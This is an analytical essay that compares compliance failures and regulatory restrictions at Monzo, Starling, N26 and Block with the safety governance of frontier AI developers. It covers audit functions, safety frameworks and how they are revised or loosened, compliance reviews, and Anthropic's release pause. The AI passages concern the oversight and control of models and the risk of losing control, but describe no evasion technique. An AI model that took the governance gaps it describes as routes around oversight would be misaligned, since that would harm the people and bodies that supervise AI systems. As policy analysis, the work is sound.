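Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei told CNN that Anthropic should continue because, if it moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology, which would also make disaster more likely. Coxon answered that a company that believes a race is inevitable should stay out of it.

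The comparison with the banks weakens here. Starling's warning failed to reach the board properly, and Monzo's reached managers who did not act on it. Anthropic's leaders have heard Coxon's warning and agree with much of it, so a better reporting line would change little. They are continuing because they judge that stopping could let a worse company take over the world. Monzo could have asked its customers one more question without facing that risk. No risk officer inside one company can settle whether Amodei is right about his competitors, but an officer can check the narrower claims the argument rests on, such as whether Anthropic's safeguards are better than theirs.

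David Robinson's complaint in *The Atlantic* in October is closer to the banks' problem, because he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and argued that the leading AI companies should work with the rigour of a nuclear plant, The News International reported. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety practices, but that does not address whether the people who write the reports can delay a launch. Robinson's departure followed reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reported link between his departure and the dismissals.

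Staff who resign in public can be mistaken, and they can be unrepresentative because satisfied staff seldom write essays about their jobs. By resigning, they also give up whatever influence they had inside the company. A company that hears its strongest criticism only from people who have left should consider whether its current staff are keeping similar concerns to themselves.

### Three lines for AI developers

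Schuett's proposal would give AI companies the three lines of defense that banks have. Research and product teams would form the first line and manage the risks of what they build. A risk team under a chief risk officer would form the second line with legal and compliance staff. They would help the first line and challenge it. Internal auditors would form the third line and answer to the board. Schuett expects this structure to expose risks that nobody is managing and to help directors oversee managers.

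*Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies*, by Ben Robinson and James Ginns, recommends the same structure and goes further. A chatbot's summary in Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *GPT-4o* lists its main proposals. Companies would state how much risk they will accept, have outsiders audit their risk management each year, and open a "speak up" channel whose reports the board could see. Governments would make risk offices and internal audit compulsory. A channel to the board might have helped at Starling, where the auditors' findings became weaker as they moved up the company, and it would work alongside any legal protection for whistleblowers.

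In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the third line. They separate audits of the model itself, audits of the systems around it, such as monitoring and access controls, and audits of governance, such as who may approve a release. Model audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they also cost the most, get in the way of launches and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap, and their results last because decision rights change less often than models. The researchers found little evidence that developers' outside reviews currently cover governance.

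They favour a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and controls who sees sensitive material. They also suggest auditing different things at different intervals. They estimate that major model releases are about 110 days apart, so a yearly audit of models would miss two or three releases between visits. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks the developers who sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage severe risks, and to report the results to the board, but it lets them choose who does the work.

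The usual objection to three lines of defence is that they can add paperwork without adding control. Schuett collects several versions of this objection. The extra layers cost time and money, and the second line may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Each line may also relax because the others exist. Schuett quotes a study of the model by Davies and Zhivitskaya: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Starling's managers fit that description, since they had different ideas of who owned the restriction. In May 2020, Monzo's board approved a statement that the bank had a low tolerance for financial crime. That same month, the bank told the FCA that it had doubts about how many of its customers lived in Britain.

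Internal audit also faces particular difficulties at AI developers. Gomez and colleagues take three from Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023): auditors may slow the release cycle, few people have the technical expertise, and independence is hard to keep in a fast-moving company that its founders still run. Schuett adds that evidence from banks may not apply to AI companies because they do more research and their risks are broader.

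These objections are strongest against audits that check whether documents exist. Starling would have failed even that test, since its consultants found no documents setting out the roles and testing duties of the first two lines. A more useful audit would take every written safety warning from the past year and trace who received it, what they decided, and when. The auditor would need to know little about how models work and would need few of developers' most closely guarded secrets. In late 2019, an auditor who did this at Monzo would have found at least three internal warnings about the same questions missing from the sign-up form, one of them reporting a breach of the law, and no change to the form.

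## Restrictions on growth, how they were broken, and how long repair took

A regulator can limit how much new risk a bank takes on until its controls catch up. The FCA did this with Monzo in August 2020 and with Starling in September 2021. Both banks agreed not to open new accounts for high-risk customers, but both then opened tens of thousands, and the FCA later fined them. Germany's regulator capped the number of new customers that the Berlin digital bank N26 could take on each month, which was a cruder limit but much easier to check.

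### What Monzo and Starling agreed to

A bank applies for a voluntary requirement at the FCA's request, and the FCA then makes it a condition of the bank's permission to operate. From the day it takes effect, the bank must comply in full and needs the FCA's agreement to change or end the terms.

Monzo agreed not to accept or process account applications from high-risk customers, including existing customers who wanted another account. Monzo had no clear definition of a high-risk customer, so the FCA supplied one in 19 sub-requirements. Applicants were high-risk if, for example, they had certain addresses or used a phone or other device that Monzo already associated with at least two other customers. Monzo could still accept applicants in some categories, but only if it did extra checks and recorded its reasons.

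Starling's restriction had 20 sub-requirements and six associated ones, and its definition of high-risk customers was partly open-ended. The definition included, but was not limited to, customers named in guidance from the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, a financial industry body, and any that Starling itself identified. Engineers cannot write a rule for a category that is still incomplete, as they can for counting how many customers share a phone.

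To comply with the restriction, a bank also had to identify high-risk applicants reliably, but the FCA had asked for the restriction because the bank could not do that. Monzo's system rated most personal customers "No Identified Risk". A halt on all new accounts would have avoided this problem, but it would have turned away a great many harmless people.

Even a competent bank was likely to breach at least one rule when it had many to follow. Suppose a bank has a 95% chance of implementing each of 20 rules correctly, and that mistakes on different rules are independent. The chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per rule, it is about 82%. A bank in this position should expect to have made a mistake and start looking for it at once.

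### How Monzo broke its restriction

Between 5 August 2020 and 30 June 2022, Monzo opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the restriction. Of these, 26,325 were for high-risk customers. For the other 6,714, Monzo had skipped the extra steps or failed to record its reasons properly.

The FCA also described a separate, less clearly defined problem. In cases connected to 167,444 accounts, Monzo did not apply some of its new checks or applied them to incorrect information. Monzo estimated that it may have accepted 34,262 high-risk customers as a result. Some of these lapses overlapped with the breaches already counted, so adding the two figures would probably overstate the total.

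The gaps suggest that Monzo thought of opening an account as one event, although its software had several ways to do it. Its checks missed applications already in progress on 5 August, accounts that it reopened, and customers under 18. An engineer asked to block high-risk sign-ups would naturally put the block in the ordinary sign-up process, where it would miss anyone who opened an account another way. The FCA itself attributes the breaches to a mix of technical flaws and human error.

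Monzo was slow to see how far the problem went. In January 2021 the FCA wrote to Monzo, stressing the restriction's importance and saying it expected the bank to ask if any of the wording was unclear. By February Monzo had reported its first breach, but it told the FCA that it had found no systemic issues and was confident in its controls. More breaches followed, and in June it promised a "top-to-bottom" review with comprehensive tests. The results reached the FCA on 6 September 2021, 13 months after the restriction began. They listed further issues, most of which had caused more breaches.

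The FCA then asked for the root causes, and Monzo hired a law firm to find them. The firm concluded that Monzo's way of managing the restriction was not robust enough. It was at times unclear who was accountable for which part, and few specialists were available to do the work. Some key employees did not know about the restriction, including people responsible for testing, who did not realise that the new controls had to satisfy its terms. A tester who doesn't know the terms can confirm that a control works as its builder intended and still miss that it leaves out a category of customer.

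The law firm also thought that the speed of the work had badly weakened the testing. Monzo should have talked more with the staff doing the work about what they could achieve in the time, and it should have taken its questions about the wording to the FCA instead of relying on its own interpretation. The FCA answered the point about speed by saying that Monzo had known the terms before they took effect. Both points seem fair. If Monzo could not build the checks by 5 August, it could have said so or stopped taking new customers for a few weeks.

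### How Starling broke its restriction

The FCA imposed Starling's restriction on 17 September 2021, 11 days after it received Monzo's account of its many breaches. Starling introduced new controls. Staff reviewed by hand any applicant whose identity document came from certain countries, senior managers had to approve politically exposed people, and the system accepted only standard UK addresses. But the bank set up no formal programme to check that these controls together met the restriction's terms.

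Starling took ten months to notice a breach. On 21 July 2022 it found that the control meant to keep out customers it had expelled over financial crime had stopped updating correctly, and 294 of them had opened new accounts. Starling had already filed suspicious activity reports on 161 of these people, and 112 matched records at CIFAS, the fraud prevention service. Starling fixed the fault within a day but didn't tell the FCA about it until 24 August, and didn't say that it had broken the restriction until 26 August.

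Starling's compliance staff then began to check the restriction more widely. They had found another 309 accounts by November and thousands by December. By September 2024 the count was 54,359 accounts for 49,183 customers. The 294 people found first were 0.6% of those customers, although the total also includes some who joined later. Starling had found the first group by tracing the people one broken control had let through, and it found the rest only when staff reviewed its compliance with the restriction as a whole.

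Starling gained nearly 600,000 customers a year on average. If most of the 49,183 joined in the 20 months before Starling introduced automated daily checks, roughly one in 20 new customers during that period was someone it had agreed not to accept. The true share may be somewhat lower, because some of these people were existing customers opening another account.

Besides confusion among senior managers over who owned the restriction, the consultants Starling hired in 2023 found that nobody had told the engineering teams about it, although those teams had to make the key system changes. The engineers presumably treated the changes as ordinary requests and had no reason to ask what would happen if one was incomplete. Starling's internal auditors did not know of the restriction until late 2022, more than a year after it began, so they could not have tested it before then.

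The FCA would eventually lift the restriction if controls improved, and managers were bound to want that. But Starling had little hope of release while it was breaking the terms, so the reports should have dealt with compliance before the question of reducing or removing the restriction. The consultants also found that some breaches were repetitive, and that Starling could have stopped them earlier if it had looked.

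Greed explains little of this. The FCA treated the breaches at both banks as negligent or inadvertent. It calculated that Starling had earned £900,000 from the 49,183 customers, about £18 each, while the bank's revenue in 2023 alone was £452.8m.

Both banks found their own breaches but reported them late. The FCA already distrusts the monitoring of firms it places under such restrictions. Yet it acknowledged in Monzo's case that it generally relies on firms to monitor these restrictions, and that breaches will probably stay hidden if a firm does not.

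### The repair

| Step | Monzo | Starling |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction begins | August 2020 | September 2021 |
| First breach reported | By February 2021 (month 6) | August 2022 (month 11) |
| Bank's own full review finished | September 2021 (month 13) | December 2022 (month 15) |
| Outsiders report on the causes | February 2022 (month 18) | September 2023 (month 24) |
| First month without a breach | Not published | Reported April 2024 (month 31) |
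| Restriction lifted | February 2025 (month 54) | Still in force in September 2024 (month 36) |

Starling's most effective repair was a simple daily test of its compliance with the restriction, which it began on 17 January 2023 and had automated by 31 May. The number of prohibited customers fell sharply, but Starling needed most of another year to achieve a month with none.

That delay is less surprising because a clean month, in which no high-risk customers get through, is hard to achieve. Suppose that 2,500 high-risk people apply each month. A control that stops 99% of them still lets in about 25. If it stops 99.9%, two or three get through in an average month, and the chance of a clean month is about 8%. For a roughly even chance, the bank has to stop about 99.97%. A restriction worded as "must not" requires the bank to let none through from the first day.

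Monzo had to repair more. It had to deal with the customers it already had, hire people and rebuild its controls.

Monzo reviewed its riskiest existing customers first. In 2021 it put 449 high-risk business customers through a stricter review and ended its relationship with 326 of them, nearly three-quarters. In early 2022 it finished the larger review of 217,000 customers, which led it to expel 44,163, about one in five. Monzo had chosen those 217,000 because they showed particular signs of risk, so the rate is weak evidence about its other customers.

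By April 2021, Monzo had expanded its financial crime teams, most of all among staff who handle customers' cases. The new controls took longer. The FCA allowed Monzo to use its new tool for assessing customers' risk on half of new personal applications in December 2021, and on all of them in June 2023. The 18 months in between gave the bank and the regulator time to see how the tool performed before Monzo used it on every application.

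The skilled person kept reporting on whether Monzo had carried out the recommendations. A final report in August 2024 found that Monzo had carried out all but one. It completed the last in November 2024, and the FCA lifted the restriction on 26 February 2025.

The FCA's findings about Monzo's weak controls before the restriction cover 22 months, from October 2018 to August 2020. Repairing those controls took about 51 months, partly because Monzo kept growing. The restriction applied only to high-risk customers, so Monzo could still accept everyone else, and its customer numbers more than doubled between February 2022 and April 2025.

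Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI model releases at about 110 days. At that pace, a developer would release about 14 models in the time Monzo needed. A developer may be able to repair a safeguard faster than a bank can, because it has fewer old customer files to go through. But if the repair took even a year, the developer would have to decide what to do about the three or so models due in the meantime.

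### BaFin's cap on N26

On 5 October 2021, BaFin, the German financial regulator, ordered the bank N26 to take no more than 50,000 new customers a month across all the countries where it operated. The order became final and binding on 6 November. BaFin's *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021) attributes shortcomings in how the bank managed its technology and outside suppliers to its substantial growth. BaFin also capped N26's exposure to loans secured on property at €500m and appointed a special commissioner to monitor the repairs.

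The cap on N26's growth was a compulsory order under the German Banking Act. BaFin linked it to an earlier order about money laundering and said that slower growth would let the bank devote more resources to identifying customers, monitoring payments and reporting suspicious activity. The cap was therefore meant mainly to give N26 time to work on these controls.

A limit like this can work because it lets the review team grow faster than the customer base. A bank with five million customers that adds 50,000 a month grows by 1% a month. If it enlarges its review team by 2% a month, any backlog eventually starts to shrink. A fixed monthly limit also becomes a smaller percentage of the customer base as the bank grows, which eases the pressure on reviewers.

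BaFin raised the limit to 60,000 in December 2023 and removed it from 1 June 2024, but its representative stayed on at the bank, Aussiedlerbote reported. The cap had lasted just under 31 months. It had stalled N26's growth, and the bank had spent more than €100m on compliance in two years, according to Sifted's *N26 growth limits lifted by German financial regulator* (2024). N26 said the cap was lifted because of its close exchange with BaFin and its investment in staff and infrastructure.

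Assessing compliance with the two British restrictions took months of investigation, whereas anyone with N26's monthly count of new customers could check whether it had kept to its cap. Some cases may be disputable, such as whether a returning customer is new, but they would hardly change the total. If N26 had exceeded the cap, BaFin would have known within weeks, and by how much. BaFin loosened the cap in stages, as it had said it might if the repairs went well, which it is unlikely to have done if the bank had been exceeding it.

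A cap is also easier to comply with. N26 only had to count new customers and stop accepting them at 50,000. Its staff did not have to assess individual customers, and an engineer could have built the counter correctly without knowing anything about BaFin.

Such a simple limit is poorly targeted. All 50,000 people admitted in a month could be money launderers without breaching it, and existing customers could send any amount of money. The limit also has to be low enough to slow growth. A cap of 50,000 a month allows 600,000 new customers a year, about what Starling gained on average, so it would barely have slowed Starling down.

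N26 complied with the cap but still had other weaknesses. In December 2025 BaFin appointed another special monitor and barred N26 from new mortgage lending in the Netherlands. A special audit in 2024, the year the cap ended, had found "serious deficiencies" in how the bank handled risk and complaints and organised its lending, RTÉ reported. N26 had by then spent hundreds of millions of euros on its controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025). Some of these failings were in lending, which a limit on customer numbers could not have fixed.

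A targeted rule works better than a cap on new customers if a bank can already tell high-risk customers from ordinary ones. Otherwise a cap is safer, and a regulator could replace it with a targeted rule as the bank's checks pass their tests. Monzo came close to this when it introduced its new risk tool in stages, although it kept taking unlimited numbers of ordinary customers throughout.

### Safety frameworks as limits that developers set themselves

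An AI developer's safety framework also restricts growth, but only once a model acquires one of the dangerous abilities the framework lists. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted 12 developers with frameworks.

Such a rule resembles the British restrictions more than BaFin's cap. To apply it, the developer has to recognise when a model has a dangerous ability, which is getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but wrote in its log of policy changes that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

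The main difference is that Monzo could not change its restriction without the FCA, while an AI developer writes its own safety framework and can revise it whenever its board agrees.

Anthropic has revised its framework most often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the ninth version since September 2023, and that version was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors.

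OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) focuses on three areas of dangerous ability, one of which is biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 the company added the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The older framework remains the foundation, according to OpenAI (2026).

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, is the fourth version since May 2024. The latest changes made it stricter. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on the Frontier Risk newsletter, the company added earlier warning levels that call for assessment and safeguards before a model reaches the critical levels. It also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, with more protection against insiders and well-funded criminal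 groups.

### Commitments that developers missed or loosened

Anthropic published an unusually specific list of its own lapses in October 2024, after the first year of its policy. It had found four:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks named in the policy for testing a model's autonomy without first amending the policy, which was ambiguous on whether it had to.
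- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for, a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than a minimal risk. The third seems the most serious, because a test that does not get a model's best performance can pass a model that should fail. The three-day delay is trivial by comparison. Yet Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That is reasonable, but the longer interval gives models more time to change. In November 2026, METR measured that the length of task a model can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it roughly triples in six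 months.

The current policy instead requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose dangers it has already analysed.

A developer can also avoid missing a commitment by changing it first. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard, the protections its policy requires once models pass certain thresholds. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone a state had compromised. Anthropic called this "a minor revision". The change may have been a sensible admission of what the company could defend against, but it also meant that Anthropic no longer promised to protect against some of the attackers who are hardest to stop.

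When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it dropped mass manipulation and disinformation from its critical risks, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) described the update as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing them. OpenAI also began publishing reports on its safeguards alongside those on its models' abilities, so the update loosened some parts of the framework and tightened others.

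The same update allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall level of risk does not rise, The Decoder reported. A bank has no such option, so Monzo could not have asked the FCA to ease its restriction on the grounds that another bank was letting criminals open accounts.

Anthropic went furthest in this direction in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it "cannot commit" to following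 the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic said it changed the policy because of a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument depends on whether a pause would leave the field to worse developers and whether it would persuade anyone else to stop. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

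It is more honest, and better, for a company that expects to break a promise under pressure to withdraw it in advance and explain why than to break it quietly. But outsiders then lose a commitment they could have held the company to. The banks' breaches can be counted only because their restrictions stayed the same while the banks failed to meet them.

Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause applies only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The company warned that it will often not know enough about its rivals to tell whether such a condition applies. Outsiders know even less, so they could hardly tell whether Anthropic had broken this commitment.

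Anthropic looked for its own lapses and published a list of those it found. A developer that has published no such list may have missed as many commitments, or more.

### Who checks compliance, and what they check

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it has followed the main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would notice a late report or a decision that never reached the board, but would not have to judge whether the safeguards work. Monzo's skilled person had a wider task, reading customer files and reworking decisions on alerts, and stayed for four years, until Monzo had met every recommendation.

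When Anthropic's risk reports go to external review, outside experts receive the full text with only legally required redactions, and the company asks them to publish their criticism within 30 days. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. Review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. In October 2026, METR questioned the method of one risk report, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

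Some of Anthropic's internal rules would also have helped Starling. Anthropic promises to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly summary of these reports. Engineers there are much more likely to know that a limit exists. These are also only written promises, but an auditor could easily test them by asking 20 engineers what the policy requires of their work.

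Anthropic also grades itself on a list of public goals, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, a method of finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that did at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. The goal was well made because it set a deadline and a standard for comparison, but Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

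The independent governance scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* are based only on published documents, so low scores are more informative than high ones. A company that has not written down who can stop a release has probably not decided who can. But a rater working from Starling's documents would have found a restriction with 20 detailed sub-requirements and a sanctions policy that covered four official lists. The rater would not have known about the 49,183 customers accepted in breach of the restriction, or that engineers had not been told about it.

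The ratings also go out of date quickly. Anthropic rewrote its framework and Google DeepMind revised its own in early 2026, so scores from 2025 describe documents that the companies have since replaced. A more useful rating would be based on evidence that a company had kept each promise in its current framework. The three-week examination of OpenAI's agent monitoring in the summer of 2026 came closer to that, because the reviewers measured how much traffic the system could cover.

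### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, nine months after it gave up its duty to pause, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. The company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The policy did not require this pause, but since April it had stated more clearly that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit.

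The pause works more like BaFin's cap than like the restrictions on Monzo and Starling, because it is close to a cap of zero and anyone can see whether a new model has gone on general sale. Outsiders can still argue over which models count as advanced, and they cannot see what the company trains or uses internally, which a pause on general release does not by itself limit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the pause in an essay. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic held back willingly in November and can end its pause on any day it chooses, whereas N26 had to wait for BaFin before it could grow freely again.

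## When regulators acted and what it cost

The FCA first criticised Monzo's customer checks in December 2017, when the bank had fewer than 600,000 customers. It restricted the bank in August 2020 and fined it in July 2025, when it had more than 12 million. Starling's case began with the bank's internal audit of November 2018 and ended with a fine in September 2024.

| Step | Monzo | Starling |
|---|---|---|
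| Earliest warning in the notice | December 2017 (FCA letter) | November 2018 (internal audit) |
| FCA's letter of concern | December 2017 | March 2021 |
| FCA requires a skilled person | August 2020 | May 2021 |
| Restriction begins | August 2020 | September 2021 |
| Fine | July 2025 | September 2024 |
| From letter to restriction | 32 months | 6 months |
| From restriction to fine | 59 months | 36 months |

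The FCA moved from letter to restriction much faster with Starling than with Monzo. It may have learned from Monzo, which had been under restriction for seven months when the FCA wrote to Starling. The fines took years in both cases. Monzo's fine came after it had finished its repairs and the FCA had lifted the restriction, so the fine itself could not have sped up the repairs, though the prospect of one may have.

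Regulators took about as long to penalize Block. Its backlog of alerts passed 169,000 in 2020, and New York fined it in April 2025. Eight other states began a joint examination in May 2023 and reported that November, but did not settle with the company until January 2025.

### How the FCA arrived at £21.1m

The FCA calculates a fine in five steps. It takes away any direct profit from the breach, then charges between 0% and 20% of the relevant revenue, depending on how serious the breach was. It adjusts the result for the firm's conduct, adds more if the sum is too small to deter breaches, and gives a discount if the firm settles.

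The FCA found no direct profit to Monzo from the breaches. It treated the weak controls before August 2020 and Monzo's later violation of a restriction as separate breaches, and assessed both at 15%.

| | Weak controls | Broken restriction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant revenue | £107.4m | £4.5m | £111.8m |
| 15% of that | £16.1m | £0.7m | £16.8m |
| Raised by 20% for conduct | £19.3m | £0.8m | £20.1m |
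| With £10m for deterrence | £19.3m | £10.8m | £30.1m |
| Less 30% for settling | £13.5m | £7.6m | £21.1m |

The 20% increase reflects the 2017 letter, the FCA's published guidance and its earlier fines on other banks, less credit for the repairs. It added about £2.3m after the discount, so Monzo paid little extra for failing to act on the main point of a warning it had received.

The £10m matters more. Without it, Monzo's penalty for breaking the restriction would have been £805,250 before the discount, because the FCA counted only the revenue from the affected accounts. The FCA thought a penalty that small might lead firms to decide that growth was worth the risk of a breach, and wrote that "the likelihood of detection of such a breach is low".

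For Starling, the FCA started with 15% of all the bank's revenue over four years (£1.119bn), or about £168m. It called this disproportionate in light of previous cases and cut it to £40m. It then took off £12m for settling and added the £900,000 Starling had earned from customers it should have refused, plus £59,426 in interest.

Starling paid 2.6% of its relevant revenue and Monzo paid 18.9%. Both calculations started from 15%, so the gap comes mainly from the cut to Starling's fine and the £10m added to Monzo's. Without these adjustments, Starling would have paid about 10.6% and Monzo about 12.6%. Both adjustments rested on the FCA's judgment, so a bank could hardly have predicted its fine from the published method.

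### Block's bill for 2025

Three sets of regulators penalised Block in the first four months of 2025.

| Regulator | Penalty | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), January | $55m | $75m to $120m in compensation for customers |
| 48 state regulators, January | $80m | An independent consultant to review its controls |
| New York, April | $40m | An independent monitor for a year |

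The penalties come to $175m, and compensation raises the total to between $250m and $295m. In July 2026 Block agreed to pay another $45m to a coalition of 46 attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Consumers Were Left High and Dry* (2026).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's order concerned fraud against customers rather than money laundering, but the lag was similar. Cash App had no live telephone support until February 2021. The number printed on its payment card led to a recording, so customers searched online for another and reached fraudsters posing as Cash App staff. Like Coinbase's contractors, Block also shortened its queue without doing the work. It cleared old complaints by sending bulk messages that asked whether the problem was still unresolved, although it had done nothing to solve it.

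### The fines against a year's revenue

| Firm | Paid | Yardstick | Share | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monzo | £21.1m | Revenue of £355.6m (March 2023) | 5.9% | 22 days |
| Starling | £29.0m | Revenue of £452.8m (2023) | 6.4% | 23 days |
| Block, 2025 | Up to $295m | Revenue of $21.9bn (2023) | 1.3% | 5 days |
| Block, 2025 | Up to $295m | Cash App's gross profit of about $4bn (2023) | 7.4% | 27 days |

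These shares are too high for a firm that kept growing after 2023. Monzo's revenue had reached about £1.2bn by 2025, so its fine was about six days' revenue. Starling and Cash App had probably grown too. New York's $40m fine alone equals about 16 hours of Block's 2023 revenue.

The NYDFS order bars Block from deducting the penalty from its taxes or recovering it from an insurer. Companies can normally deduct the salaries of compliance staff, so a dollar of fines costs more after tax than a dollar spent on controls.

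### The incentive to fall behind

A firm can strengthen its controls now or grow first and repair them later. Growing first pays if

G > p × F ÷ (1 + r)^t

G is the extra profit from growing sooner, including what the firm saves on controls. The chance of being caught is p, and F is the fine plus every other cost of being caught. The firm pays F after t years, and r is the yearly rate at which it discounts future money. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in much this way in 1968.

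The accounts affected by Monzo's breach of its restriction brought in £4.47m. To apply the formula, suppose a fifth of that was profit, or about £890,000, and that Monzo discounted future costs at 10% a year.

- Without the extra £10m, the fine would have been £564,000 after the settlement discount. Monzo paid almost five years after the restriction began, so that would have been worth about £350,000 at the start. Breaking the restriction would have paid even if a fine had been certain.
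- With the extra £10m, the fine was £7.6m, worth about £4.7m at the start. Breaking the restriction would have paid only if the chance of a fine was below about 19%.

There is no sign that Monzo made such a calculation, but the example shows why a fine based only on the revenue from a breach is a weak deterrent when the firm is unlikely to be caught and would pay only years later.

For a fast-growing firm, delay reduces the burden of a fine more through revenue growth than through discounting. Monzo's £21.1m fine was nearly eight times its revenue in February 2018, which was £2.7m according to the notice, and paying it then would probably have caused the bank to fail. By 2025 the fine was about six days' revenue. The FCA's method partly corrects for this because it takes a percentage of revenue, which rises as a firm grows. But the FCA uses revenue from the years of the breach, and the firm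 pays from the larger revenue of a later year.

### Whether falling behind paid

The notices don't estimate how much firms gained in total from weak controls. The £900,000 that the FCA attributed to Starling's breach covers only interest, fees and commission from the prohibited customers. It leaves out whatever the bank saved by understaffing its financial crime team and any growth it gained from quick sign-ups.

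A rough comparison suggests G could have been large. Monzo's revenue rose by about £200m between February 2022 and March 2023. If better controls had delayed that growth by six weeks, the bank would have lost more revenue in a year than it paid in fines, although revenue is not profit.

The evidence on whether controls slow growth is mixed. Monzo's customers more than doubled between February 2022 and April 2025, while the bank was under restriction and its sign-up checks were much stricter than before. Monzo might therefore have lost little growth by introducing stricter checks in 2018. Block's experience suggests a larger effect. It introduced new controls in 2023, and analysts at Jefferies thought their effect on growth in Cash App's active users had already occurred by the time New York fined the company, according to American Banker's *New York fines Block for Cash App anti-money-laundering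 lapses* (2025).

The three firms are also a poor sample for settling the question, because all of them survived and all of them got caught. The sample leaves out firms that fell behind on controls and escaped notice, which would have kept their gains, and firms that fell behind and collapsed, which would have lost everything. The cases show that a firm can lag for years, pay the fine and remain large, but not that it did better than it would have with sound controls.

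The formula also treats the firm as one person. Both British notices fine only the bank, so the cost falls on whoever owns the shares years later. A manager promoted for fast growth in 2019 may have left by then.

### Costs that no fine includes

Meeting regulators' other demands may have cost companies more than the fines did. N26 spent more than €100m on compliance in two years, several times Monzo's FCA fine, while BaFin's cap stalled its growth. N26 should have spent some of that money earlier, so only the extra cost of doing the work late and in a hurry belongs in F.

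Companies that fix their controls late have to go back over old records. Starling spent May 2023 to September 2024 reviewing its past payments. If each of the 795,712 alerts took ten minutes to check, the review took about 133,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 80 people. With working software, Starling would still have had to review many of those alerts, but it could have done so day by day as they came in.

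Outside supervisors also take up managers' attention. Under the State Money Transmission Regulators' *Settlement Agreement and Consent Order*, a consultant had nine months to report on Block's controls. Block then had 90 days to write a repair plan and 12 months to complete it, unless the consultant agreed Block needed longer. A compliance committee had to meet at least quarterly and report to the board each time. The CFPB separately required a yearly progress report, approved by the board and sworn to under penalty of perjury. New York's monitor was in addition to both.

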